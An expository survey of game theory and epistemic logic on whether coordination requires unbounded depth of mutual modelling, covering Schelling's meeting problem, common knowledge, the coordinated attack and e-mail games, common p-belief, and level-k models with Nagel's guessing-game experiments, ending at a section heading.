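# Does good coordination require unbounded depth of mutual modelling between agents?

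## What coordination, mutual modelling and depth mean

Agents often have to choose actions that fit together without being able to talk first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls such agents players. To choose well, a player needs some idea of what the others will do. The others are in the same position, so a player may also have to consider what they expect that player to do, which is called mutual modelling. Since the 1960s, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied how many layers of mutual modelling good coordination requires, and AI researchers now ask the same question about software agents.

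Thomas Schelling gave the standard example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed on a place to meet. He wants to go where she will go, but she will go where she expects him, which is, in Schelling's words, "wherever the first predicts the second to predict the first to go", and so on without end. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the store has four floors and the couple are Liz and Robert. Robert has good reason to search the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will search it, and she will search it only if she is confident enough that he will. So he needs an expectation about what she expects, then one about what she expects him to expect, and so on, with no natural stopping point.

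Most couples would find each other anyway. If both love cappuccino, both go to the coffee bar. The regress is a puzzle about what justifies Robert's confidence, but that doesn't mean anyone has to work through it to meet. Software agents, however, can get stuck in it. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which agents built on the language model Qwen3 made guesses and received feedback that also depended on other agents' guesses. In some cases the agents identified the infinite regress in their written reasoning and settled for a practical simplification. In others the reasoning failed to terminate, which the researchers attributed to uncertainty about the other agents rather than an error of logic.

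### Two games

Two generals face a weak enemy, and each must decide alone whether to attack. Strzalecki (2014) uses the payoffs below in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*. The first number in each cell is the first general's payoff.

| Joint attack | Second general attacks | Second general stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First general attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **First general stays out** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

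A best response is the action with the highest average payoff for a player, given what that player believes the others will do. Suppose the first general thinks the second will attack with probability *p*. Attacking then has an average payoff of *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, and staying out has a payoff of 0, so attacking is the best response when *p* is above two-thirds. To be "confident enough" in Robert's sense, each general must think the other is at least two-thirds likely to attack, and must therefore suppose that the other is probably just as confident.

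A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* splits the idea into two conditions: every player acts optimally on some belief about the others, and those beliefs are correct. The joint-attack game has two equilibria without randomising, one where both generals attack and one where both stay out. (In a third, each attacks with probability two-thirds, and the average payoff is zero.) Only attacking together is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Both generals prefer it, but correct beliefs and optimal choices are equally compatible with both staying out. The problem of settling on the same equilibrium when a game has several is called equilibrium selection.

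Games of this sort are coordination problems, in which each player does best by matching or fitting the other's action. Often the players don't care which solution they reach. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greeting by shaking hands, bowing or kissing on the cheek, any of which works once a group has settled on it. In the joint attack, however, one equilibrium is better for everyone but riskier to aim for.

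The prisoner's dilemma poses a different difficulty.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any payoffs ranked in the same order as 5 > 3 > 1 > 0 give the same structure. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) writes this order as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best response to every belief about the other player, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each player 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3. A game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would gain from joint cooperation, is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation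 is efficient, and so are the two outcomes in which only one player defects, since any move away from them leaves the lone defector worse off. Arguments about cooperation concern mutual cooperation, the efficient outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium.

### Four things called depth

The depth of mutual modelling is the number of nested steps in "I predict that you predict that I...". Researchers use "depth" to count at least four kinds of step.

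Logicians classify mutual knowledge by order. Suppose every student in a class knows that the lecturer will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who knows. This is mutual knowledge of order one. If everyone also knows that everyone knows it, the order is two, and each further "everyone knows that" adds one. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order. A student can create it by announcing the delay aloud to the class.

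Economists more often count steps of best response. For Strzalecki, a player with bound *k* can apply the best-response rule at most *k* times, starting from a guess about how someone who does not reason strategically would act. The level-*k* player of experimental economics, who best-responds to the belief that others reason exactly *k* − 1 steps, is one example. In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) point out that a level-2 player may stop after two steps either because she can't go further or because she believes that her opponent stops after one. Both kinds of player choose the same action, but only the second would reason further if she learned that her opponent was cleverer than she had assumed. Liu and Ziegler therefore track the order of a player's reasoning separately from her level. As early as 1935, Oskar Morgenstern wrote that the chain of conjectured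 reactions breaks off fairly soon.

For computer programs, the steps of mutual modelling can be nested simulations or proofs. Game theorists study program games, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a variant that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two copies of this variant play each other, each simulation may start another, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating. Depth here is the number of nested simulations that actually run, which varies randomly between games.

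Machine-learning researchers count orders of learning-awareness. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of agents that repeatedly adjust their own parameters to reduce a loss. An agent of order 0 adjusts as though its partner's parameters were fixed. An agent of order 1, using an algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), assumes that its partner will take an order-0 step and accounts for its own influence on that step. An agent of order *n* + 1 assumes a partner of order *n*. These orders nest predictions about how the other agent will change, which differ considerably from beliefs about what it knows.

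A result about one kind of depth need not hold for another, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. A player who iterates best responses reaches defection at the first step and stays there. Nested proof can lead to cooperation instead. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots with a limit on proof length both cooperate once the limit is large enough. They don't deadlock, even though each searches for a proof that the other cooperates and neither has an instruction to move first. Orders of knowledge also differ from these other kinds of depth. Liz and Robert can have common knowledge that the store has four floors, that both are rational and that both want to meet, and still have no idea which floor to search.

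### What the depth might be for

Agents could need deep mutual modelling to predict each other, select among equilibria, or make cooperation worthwhile in a social dilemma. People often conflate these tasks when they argue about how much modelling coordination requires.

Predicting a partner's actions may take very little modelling. A general whose partner always attacks at dawn can predict the next attack from a record of past ones, without a theory of what the partner thinks. Nested modelling becomes useful when the partner is also reasoning, and the right depth then depends on how many steps the partner takes. A player who assumes that a one-step opponent reasons three steps ahead may well predict the wrong move. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) cites tests by de Weerd and colleagues, who set artificial agents against each other in repeated rock-paper-scissors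 and in negotiation. In those settings, the agents gained no significant benefit from reasoning deeper than two levels.

Selection is harder to achieve through depth alone. In the joint attack, suppose a general starts by guessing that an unreasoning player tosses a coin. Attacking against a coin-tosser yields −0.5 on average, so the general stays out, and every further step of best response gives the same answer. If the starting guess is that an unreasoning player attacks, every step leads to attacking. The extra steps only repeat the choice that the first guess produced. If the two generals start from different guesses, one of them attacks alone and loses 2, however many steps each has taken. They lack a common starting point, which a habit or a conspicuous coffee bar can supply.

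The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a related case from David Lewis, the philosopher whose 1969 book *Convention* introduced the technical term "common knowledge". Two people each believe that the other follows a pattern mindlessly, so each does best to follow it too, and they coordinate. Lewis refused to call this a convention because both hold a false belief about the other. His objection concerns the definition of a convention. The two people's models of each other are shallow and mistaken, but they get as good a payoff as any other pair would.

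Even perfect prediction is not enough to produce cooperation in a social dilemma. A player who knows for certain that the other will cooperate gets 5 by defecting, more than by cooperating. Cooperation becomes the better choice only if the players' choices are linked, for instance because the game repeats or because each can read the other's program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses similarity as one such link. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An agent that counts only what its choice causes will defect, which is the standard choice in game theory. The two agents differ over what makes a choice rational, and deeper mutual modelling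 would not resolve that difference.

Greater depth can also reduce cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma that repeats a known number of times. Players defect in the last round because nothing follows it, so they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. But this argument reaches the first round only if the players have mutual knowledge of the game's length to an order at least as great as the number of rounds. With fewer orders, the argument stops before the first round and some cooperation remains.

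### Unrolling a regress and solving it

Agents can work through "I predict that you predict..." one layer at a time from some starting point. Or they can look for a fixed point, which is a belief or strategy that stays the same when the reasoning step is applied. Nash equilibrium is a familiar example. If both generals plan to attack, and each works out a best response to the other's plan, both will still plan to attack. Checking this takes one step for each general. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

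Common knowledge also has a fixed-point description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this analysis, by Gilbert Harman and Jon Barwise, with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest and says aloud that it was his fault. The waiter and guest are then in a situation in which both have heard the apology and both know that they are in that very situation. Because this description refers to itself, every order of "he knows that she knows" follows from it and need not be listed separately. Barwise argued in *Three views of common knowledge* that the step-by-step and fixed-point views are not equivalent, but later writers proved them equivalent under the usual axioms for knowledge.

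The practical difference is clearest among learning agents, because there the unrolled series can diverge. Willi and colleagues measured how far pairs of agents were from consistency, the condition that each agent's update is the right one given the other's actual update. In the Tandem game, a test with small assumed learning steps (a rate of 0.1) reduced the error from 0.08 at order 1 to 0.000002 at order 6. At a rate of 1, more depth made the agents' assumptions about each other worse, and the error grew from 128 to 131,072 over the same orders. Their method, COLA, skips the series and trains a neural network for each agent's update until the two updates satisfy the consistency equations. Its error was practically zero at both rates.

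Meulemans and colleagues treat beliefs the same way. Their idealised agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, including other agents. If the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers, its predictions converge on the truth, and the agents' predictions of one another become consistent. The researchers describe this as infinite-order theory of mind, where theory of mind is the capacity to represent what another agent believes or intends. No agent in the model works through the levels one by one. "Unbounded depth" can thus mean either an endless computation or a state of belief that would remain unchanged after any number of further steps, and an agent's finiteness by itself rules out only the endless computation.

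The joint attack has three fixed points, counting the randomised one. The definition of a fixed point does not single out the good one, so the agents still need a way to select it.

### The question in testable form

The efficient outcome might require unlimited depth, a large but finite depth, or only a little depth together with something else, such as a shared signal or a self-referring proof. If it requires unlimited depth, agents with a finite cap should fail however high the cap is. If a large finite depth is enough, agents should begin to succeed at some threshold depth. If shallow agents need only that addition, those that have it should succeed where deeper agents without it fail.

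For orders of knowledge, examples of the first two answers have existed for decades. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a puzzle in which *k* children with muddy foreheads can work out their own condition with *k* orders of mutual knowledge but not with *k* − 1. It also describes two generals who must attack simultaneously but can communicate only through messengers who may be captured. No finite order is enough for the generals. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) makes the line between "unlimited" and "large" less sharp by noting that in a system with finitely many internal states, common knowledge amounts to mutual knowledge of some large finite order. The generals cannot reach that order either, so the infinity in the definition is not the reason they fail. For people, *Open Problems in Cooperative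 AI* offers a version of the third answer, that two or three orders may be enough in practice, with cues such as eye contact replacing the rest.

Much also depends on what "need" means. In Halpern and Moses's problem, the generals must never attack alone. The payoffs in the joint-attack table make some risk acceptable, since a general who is 90% sure that the other will attack expects to gain 0.7 by attacking. A depth that doesn't guarantee a joint attack could still be enough to make attacking worth the risk.

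## Why endless mutual knowledge seemed necessary, 1969 to 1989

The claim that coordination needs every order of mutual knowledge began as a claim about how to define a convention. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis tried to distinguish a convention, such as the meaning of a word, from a coincidence of behaviour. If Liz and Robert both pick the second floor by luck, they meet but follow no convention. The same is true if each takes the other for an automaton, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this mistake can recur at a higher order. Liz may expect Robert to choose the second floor thoughtfully, but go there only because she wrongly thinks that he takes her for an automaton. A similar error could occur at the third order or the fourth, and no requirement covering a finite number of orders excludes them all. Lewis therefore defined a convention as an equilibrium that people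 follow in a recurring coordination problem because they have common knowledge that they all prefer to follow it.

Liz and Robert still meet despite such mistakes. To show that coordination itself needs infinite depth, someone had to find a task that agents with any finite order of mutual knowledge would fail.

### Aumann's definition

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically. He started with every state the world might be in and, for each person, grouped together the states she cannot tell apart. She knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the actual state. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the actual one through a chain in which, at each step, someone cannot tell one state from the next.

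Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads and each sees only the other's. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy. But Alice cannot rule out that only Bob is muddy, and if that were so, Bob could not rule out that nobody is. These two steps lead to a state in which nobody is muddy, so the fact that someone is muddy is not common knowledge. If their father announces it to them both, it becomes common knowledge, because he would not have said so if nobody were muddy.

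With finitely many states, the search for a counterexample ends, so nobody has to write out an infinite list of "she knows that he knows". The standard is still strict, because one counterexample at the end of a very long chain rules out common knowledge. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. They can differ if they are only first-order mutual knowledge.

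Under Aumann's definition, people know everything that follows from what they have observed. Halpern and Moses make the same assumption about computer processors, so under their definition a processor can know something without performing any computation. Agents who lack common knowledge in this sense lack evidence, so more thinking would not help them.

### The coordinated attack

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described the coordinated attack problem, a task for which no finite order of mutual knowledge is enough. General A sends General B a messenger saying, "Let's attack at dawn". The messenger arrives, but A doesn't know that, and B would never attack without the message, so A needs a confirmation. B sends one, but he doesn't know whether it arrives, and he knows that A won't attack without it. Each message that arrives adds one order of mutual knowledge, but its sender doesn't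 know that it arrived.

A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack. If none has arrived, B has heard nothing and does not attack. Now suppose that *k* messages are never enough, but that under some plan the generals attack after *k* + 1. The general who sent the last message does not know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. The plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, so the other would attack too. Then *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

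They also show why the generals cannot attack together without common knowledge. A general who follows a fixed plan acts on what he has seen, so if he attacks, he would attack in every state that looks the same to him. The guarantee implies that the other general would attack in those states too. Therefore, whenever both attack, both know that both are attacking. The same step applies to that knowledge, so both also know that both know, and so on without end, which makes the attack common knowledge. But over a channel that may lose any message, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so even if no messages had arrived. The generals would not attack if no messages arrived, so they never attack.

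The difficulty remains even when delivery is reliable, if its timing is uncertain. Halpern and Moses describe two processors, R2 and D2, whose messages always arrive, either at once or after a fixed delay of, say, one second. R2 sends a message without a timestamp. After one second, R2 can be sure that D2 has it. D2 must allow for instant delivery, so it has to wait a second after receipt before it can be sure that R2 is sure. R2 must allow for late delivery, so it has to wait two seconds after sending before it knows that D2 is sure of this. Every further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the processors never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and R2 timestamps the message, they have common knowledge one second after it is sent.

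No real system keeps perfect time, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge, even among people. The muddy children, for example, do not all grasp their father's sentence at the same instant. Yet people and computers reach agreements every day. Halpern and Moses explain that only guaranteed, perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and few tasks need such action. The generals still cannot guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But a simple plan is enough if they accept a high probability that the other will attack.

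### Rubinstein's e-mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that the problem can persist even when the generals weigh risks instead of demanding guarantees. In the version that Strzalecki analyses, the enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong. A general who stays out gets 0. One who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is weak and the other general also attacks, and −2 otherwise.

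Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, his computer e-mails the second general's computer, which automatically confirms, and the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails with probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Each general then sees how many messages his computer has sent and decides what to do. If *n* messages arrived, the generals have mutual knowledge of order *n* that the enemy is weak. If ε is 1% and the enemy is weak, 99 messages arrive on average.

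Neither general ever attacks, however many messages arrive. The induction starts with the first general, who stays out if he learns that the enemy is strong. If the second general has received nothing, either the enemy is strong, which had probability 1/2, or the enemy is weak and the first message failed, which had probability ε/2. The enemy is therefore strong with probability 1/(1 + ε), so the second general would lose on average by attacking, even if the first general would attack a weak enemy.

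Suppose the first general knows that the enemy is weak but has received no reply. Either his message failed, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first explanation is always slightly more likely because the second also requires a successful delivery. He therefore puts the chance that his message failed at 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half. If it did fail, the second general has received nothing and will not attack. The chance that the second general will join an attack is therefore less than one half, and the first general needs it to be two-thirds.

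| What the general has seen | Main danger | Its probability when ε = 1% | Best possible average payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second general: no message | Enemy is strong | 0.990 | −1.97 |
| First general: sent one message, no reply | His message failed | 0.503 | −0.51 |
| Second general: sent one confirmation, no reply | His confirmation failed | 0.503 | −0.51 |
| Either general: any later message unanswered | His last message failed | 0.503 | −0.51 |

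After sending one confirmation, the second general knows that the enemy is weak and that the first general knows it. But he thinks his confirmation probably failed. If it did, the first general has had no reply and stays out, as the previous step established, so the second general stays out too. The same reasoning applies to a first general who has sent two messages, and to every later count, because the last message probably failed and the other general stays out if it did. A more reliable channel does not help, since the probability that a message failed when no reply comes falls towards one half but never below it.

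If the generals had common knowledge that the enemy was weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium worth 1 to each. After a thousand delivered messages, attacking together is still not an equilibrium, and each gets 0. Equilibrium play can therefore change abruptly between very many orders of mutual knowledge and all orders. The theorem holds without assuming that the generals' beliefs about each other are correct, because staying out is the only plan that survives if each general discards actions that are never best responses, expects the other to do the same, and so on.

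The argument against attacking does need generals who carry out the whole induction and expect the same of each other. To rule out an attack after a hundred delivered messages, a general must go through more than a hundred steps of best response, each relying on the other general having completed the previous step. So the game involves two kinds of depth, the orders of knowledge that the messages create and the steps of best response that the generals must work through. Each extra message adds one step to the argument. Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way because he thought they do not use mathematical induction when they reason. Strzalecki later proved that generals with limited depth of reasoning can attack after enough messages, as laboratory subjects did at first.

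*Faulty Communication* makes the result less dependent on the details of the mail system by extending it to messages with more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### Common *p*-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989), a reply published the same year, relaxed the requirement of certainty by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with at least that probability, everyone believes to the same degree that everyone does, and so on through every order. If *p* is 1, this is in effect common knowledge.

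Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain how high *p* must be. Suppose a game has finitely many players and actions, and an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs in which each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone. It remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common *p*-belief, for some *p* below 1. In the joint attack, the required *p* is two-thirds. If each general attacks exactly when it is common two-thirds-belief that the enemy is weak, each is confident enough that the other will attack to be willing to attack too.

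The generals can check for common *p*-belief without going through infinitely many orders of belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a short test, due to Monderer and Samet. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has occurred that also makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least *p*.

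The e-mail exchange fails this test for every *p* of one half or more. For both generals to be confident that the enemy is weak, one message must arrive. For both to be confident that they share this confidence, a confirmation must arrive too, because without one the first general thinks his message was probably lost. Each further level of confidence takes another message, so no number of messages supplies every level. Rubinstein's theorem still holds, and common *p*-belief explains it, because even a thousand messages do not bring the generals close to common knowledge in the sense that matters for their payoffs.

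Morris and Shin then remove the confirmations. The first general sends a single message if the enemy is weak, and the second does not reply. When the message arrives, the second general is certain that the enemy is weak, and the first is 1 − ε sure that it arrived. Its arrival is therefore a (1 − ε)-evident event. If ε is below one-third, there is an equilibrium in which the first general attacks whenever the enemy is weak and the second attacks whenever he gets the message. With ε at 1%, they attack together in 99% of the cases in which the enemy is weak. They have only first-order mutual knowledge, whereas generals with a hundred orders of it do not attack in Rubinstein's game. This is because a general who expects a confirmation there has reason to doubt that his message arrived when he hears nothing, while the first general here expects no reply and so learns nothing from silence.

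This comparison limits what anyone can infer from the e-mail game. Rubinstein proved that a large finite order of knowledge may be insufficient for a joint attack, but not that an infinite order is necessary, and generals who accept a 1% risk don't need one.

The e-mail theorem depends on attacking being the riskier choice. Morris and Shin consider generals who also lose if they stay out while the other attacks. With a loss of 2, each general prefers to attack if there is at least a 40% chance that the other will. The first general without a reply has a 49.7% chance of being joined, so the induction stops there and the confirmations do no harm. Morris and Shin show that when the threshold for attacking is below one half, a joint attack is an equilibrium under any communication system, provided that the enemy is probably weak to begin with. If the enemy is strong only 5% of the time, its weakness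 is common 40%-belief at least 85% of the time.

Coordination is even easier for generals who are bound to follow orders. Even with the full exchange of confirmations, a commander who cares about the army's average payoff would tell the first general to attack if the enemy is weak, and the second to attack on receiving any message. This plan succeeds almost every time the enemy is weak. It fails only if the first general can reconsider when no reply comes, and would rather stay out than risk attacking alone.

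Common *p*-belief also has limits. Morris and Shin give the example of two generals in peacetime who meet on Main Street every weekend. They prefer the open-air bar at one end when it is dry and the restaurant at the other end when it is wet, but each may wait anywhere in between. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. Each does best by standing at the other's expected position. If one general's dry and wet spots are a distance *d* apart, the other's best spots are (1 − 2ε)*d* apart, and the first general's best reply to those is closer together still. The distance stops shrinking only at zero, so in every equilibrium both generals ignore the weather, however good the forecast. Fine adjustment along a continuous range would require common knowledge. But if 1% of forecasts are wrong, each step of best response shrinks the distance by just 2%, so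 this failure, too, depends on a very long chain of reasoning.

Common *p*-belief still requires every order of belief, but at lower confidence. Each order concerns what both people believe. Morris contrasts this with the chain "I believe that you believe that I believe...", in which each step concerns one person's belief. The two hierarchies are equivalent for knowledge but not for probabilities below 1, because two things can each be likely without being likely together. In Morris's example with six equally likely states, the person-by-person chain holds at every order at a confidence of 0.6, but the hierarchy of what both believe fails at the third order. The hierarchy of what both believe is the one that protects an equilibrium, so even an endless chain of "I predict that you predict" can be insufficient.

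### Public events

Lewis had already offered an account that includes every order without requiring anyone to compute them. It relies on reasons to believe, which a person has whenever her evidence supports a conclusion, even if she never draws it. She can therefore have infinitely many reasons without infinite effort. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because his definition doesn't guarantee knowledge or even truth.

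Bozdag and Roy (2025) set out his conditions in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, using a formulation by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden. In the earlier example, a student announces in class that the lecturer will be late. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe that it took place, that everyone else has reason to believe it took place, and that the lecturer will be late. The students also share standards of reasoning, so each can attribute to the others the inferences she draws from the announcement.

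Every order of the hierarchy follows from four conditions. Each student has reason to believe that the lecturer will be late. She also has reason to believe that her neighbour has the same evidence and draws the same conclusion, which gives her a second-order reason. Her neighbour can make that inference too, which gives her a third-order reason, and so on. To have all these reasons, a student only needs to notice that she is in a room where someone spoke aloud.

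Psychologists found the regress in ordinary speech. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, observed that a speaker who says "that animal" seems to need an infinite series of checks on what the listener knows about what the speaker knows. Yet speakers choose such phrases within seconds. According to *Multiple Perspectives Theory*, Clark and Marshall's answer was that speakers rely on rules of thumb about shared physical and linguistic experience instead of computing the series. They identified two main sources of common knowledge. Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means because they belong to the same community, and the muddy children have common knowledge of their father's announcement because they were all present. Halpern and Moses point out that the information would have been useless if he had told each child privately.

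This reply is also consistent with the e-mail theorem. The generals' messages are private, so no event in the exchange is open to both of them in the way the father's announcement is open to the children. They could solve this problem by meeting or by watching the same beacon. Lewis, Clark and Marshall instead dispute the inference that, because coordination rests on common knowledge, coordinating agents must work through endless layers.

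The philosopher Harvey Lederman argued that public events don't supply common knowledge in Aumann's strict sense. He imagined a game show in which two contestants, Roman and Columba, see each other and a sailboat with a 300 cm mast. If the mast is over 100 cm and both press a button, they win $1,000 each. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is too short, pays $100. Neither can judge height exactly. If the margin of error is 10 cm, for example, Roman cannot rule out that the mast looks 290 cm tall to Columba, who in that case could not rule out that it looks 280 cm tall to Roman. After twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so the contestants lack common knowledge that the mast is over 100 cm, even though both can easily see that it is.

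Bozdag and Roy accept this argument and defend Lewis. Failing to rule out a height of 290 cm is much weaker than having a reason to believe it. The contestants can still have common reason to believe that the mast is tall enough, because only the chain of possibilities, not any chain of reasons, runs below 100 cm. The silent general in the e-mail game is worse off than Roman, because the evidence does favour the conclusion that his last message failed.

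The contestants' payoffs also make strict common knowledge unnecessary. Pressing is worthwhile for a contestant who sees that the mast is tall enough and thinks the other is more than 1/11 likely to press. The generals need more confidence than that, but not certainty. Suppose a scout lights the beacon only when the enemy is weak, and whenever it burns, each general is at least two-thirds sure that both have seen it. The beacon is then a two-thirds-evident event, and there is an equilibrium in which both attack when they see it. Each general can follow that plan by looking at the hill, provided both have learned to treat the beacon as a call to attack.

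## Level-k models and the depth measured in people, 1993 to 2015

Rubinstein's theorem concerns generals who can carry out a hundred or more steps of best response and expect the same of each other. In the 1990s, economists began to measure how many steps people actually take. The joint attack is poorly suited to this because every step after the first leads to the same choice. Experimenters therefore looked for games in which each extra step changes the choice, so that they could infer a player's depth from what she chose.

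### The guessing game

In the best-known of these games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936, when he compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants find prettiest.

The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody has reason to guess above 66.7. A player who expects the others to see this has no reason to guess above 44.4, and one who expects them to see that too has no reason to guess above 29.6. Each further step of reasoning lowers the limit, but it reaches 0 only after infinitely many steps. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

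In the mid-1990s Rosemarie Nagel, and separately Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, proposed that people start from a simple assumption about the other players and reason only a few steps from it. In their level-*k* model, a level-0 player does not think about the others, and modellers usually assume that she picks at random, so her average guess is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level 1 and guesses 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and in general a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. (Each player's own guess also moves the average, but in a large group the effect is small.) Level-0 players need not exist. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) treats level 0 as a level-1 player's starting assumption about the others.

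A level-2 player in this model is certain that everyone else is at level 1, and a level-5 player is certain that everyone else is at level 4, so the highest levels have the least accurate beliefs. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed this. Their players know that others stop at various lower levels, and in what proportions, but think that nobody reasons as far as they do. The share of the population at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

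*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. A level-*k* player ignores everyone at her own level or above and rescales the rest, so she believes that the share of others at level *h* is

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / (*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)).

If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

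Both models extend to other games. Suppose a player at level *h* takes action *b* with probability *P*ₕ(*b*). A level-*k* player chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ *q*ₖ(*b*) × *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the other player's actions, *u* is her payoff and *q*ₖ(*b*) is the probability she gives to *b*. In the level-*k* model, *q*ₖ(*b*) is simply *P*ₖ₋₁(*b*). In the cognitive hierarchy it is the average of *P*ₕ(*b*) over all lower levels *h*, weighted by *g*ₖ(*h*). In either model one can calculate upwards from level 0, and no player has to find a fixed point.

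| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-*k* model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | – | 0 | 22.3 |

In the level-*k* model, deeper reasoning moves a player's guess towards the equilibrium. In the cognitive hierarchy model, her guess instead approaches 22.3, two-thirds of the population's average guess, and is nearly there by level 4. Camerer and colleagues point out that players at neighbouring high levels eventually have the same beliefs and payoffs, so further reasoning stops improving their results.

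### What Nagel's players guessed

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran ten classroom sessions of 15 to 18 people. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13. The winning number was two-thirds of the average guess for 67 players, half the average for 48 and four-thirds for 51. With a multiplier of two-thirds, the average first-round guess was 37. Among players with a multiplier below one, nobody guessed 0 in the first round and only 6% guessed below 10.

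Nagel used different multipliers partly to find out where people's reasoning starts. When the multiplier is two-thirds, players who begin at 100 and rule out hopeless guesses should cluster near 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and those who begin at 50 should cluster near 33.3 and 22.2. The guesses fitted a start at 50. With both multipliers below one, almost half of all first guesses were close to the numbers reached by one or two steps from 50, and few fell between those numbers. Across all the sessions, only 6 to 10% of players went three steps or more.

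Two steps of reasoning was also roughly the best depth for winning. In the two-thirds sessions the best guess was about 25, and about a quarter of the players chose a number near it, so they would have beaten someone who had reasoned all the way to 0.

After each round, Nagel wrote every guess and the average on the blackboard. In the four two-thirds sessions, the median guess was between 28 and 35 in the first round and between 3 and 10 in the fourth. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. The starting point had moved down, but most players still took no more than three steps from it. With a multiplier of one-half, a fifth of the players went further than that in the last round. So a group can come close to an equilibrium infinitely many steps away without anyone reasoning very far, if it can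 play repeatedly and see the results of each round.

Nagel thought that even this count overstated the reasoning in later rounds. A simpler rule, that people shift their next guess in the direction that would have served them better last time, fitted 73% of the changes made by players who had just won nothing.

### Many games for each person

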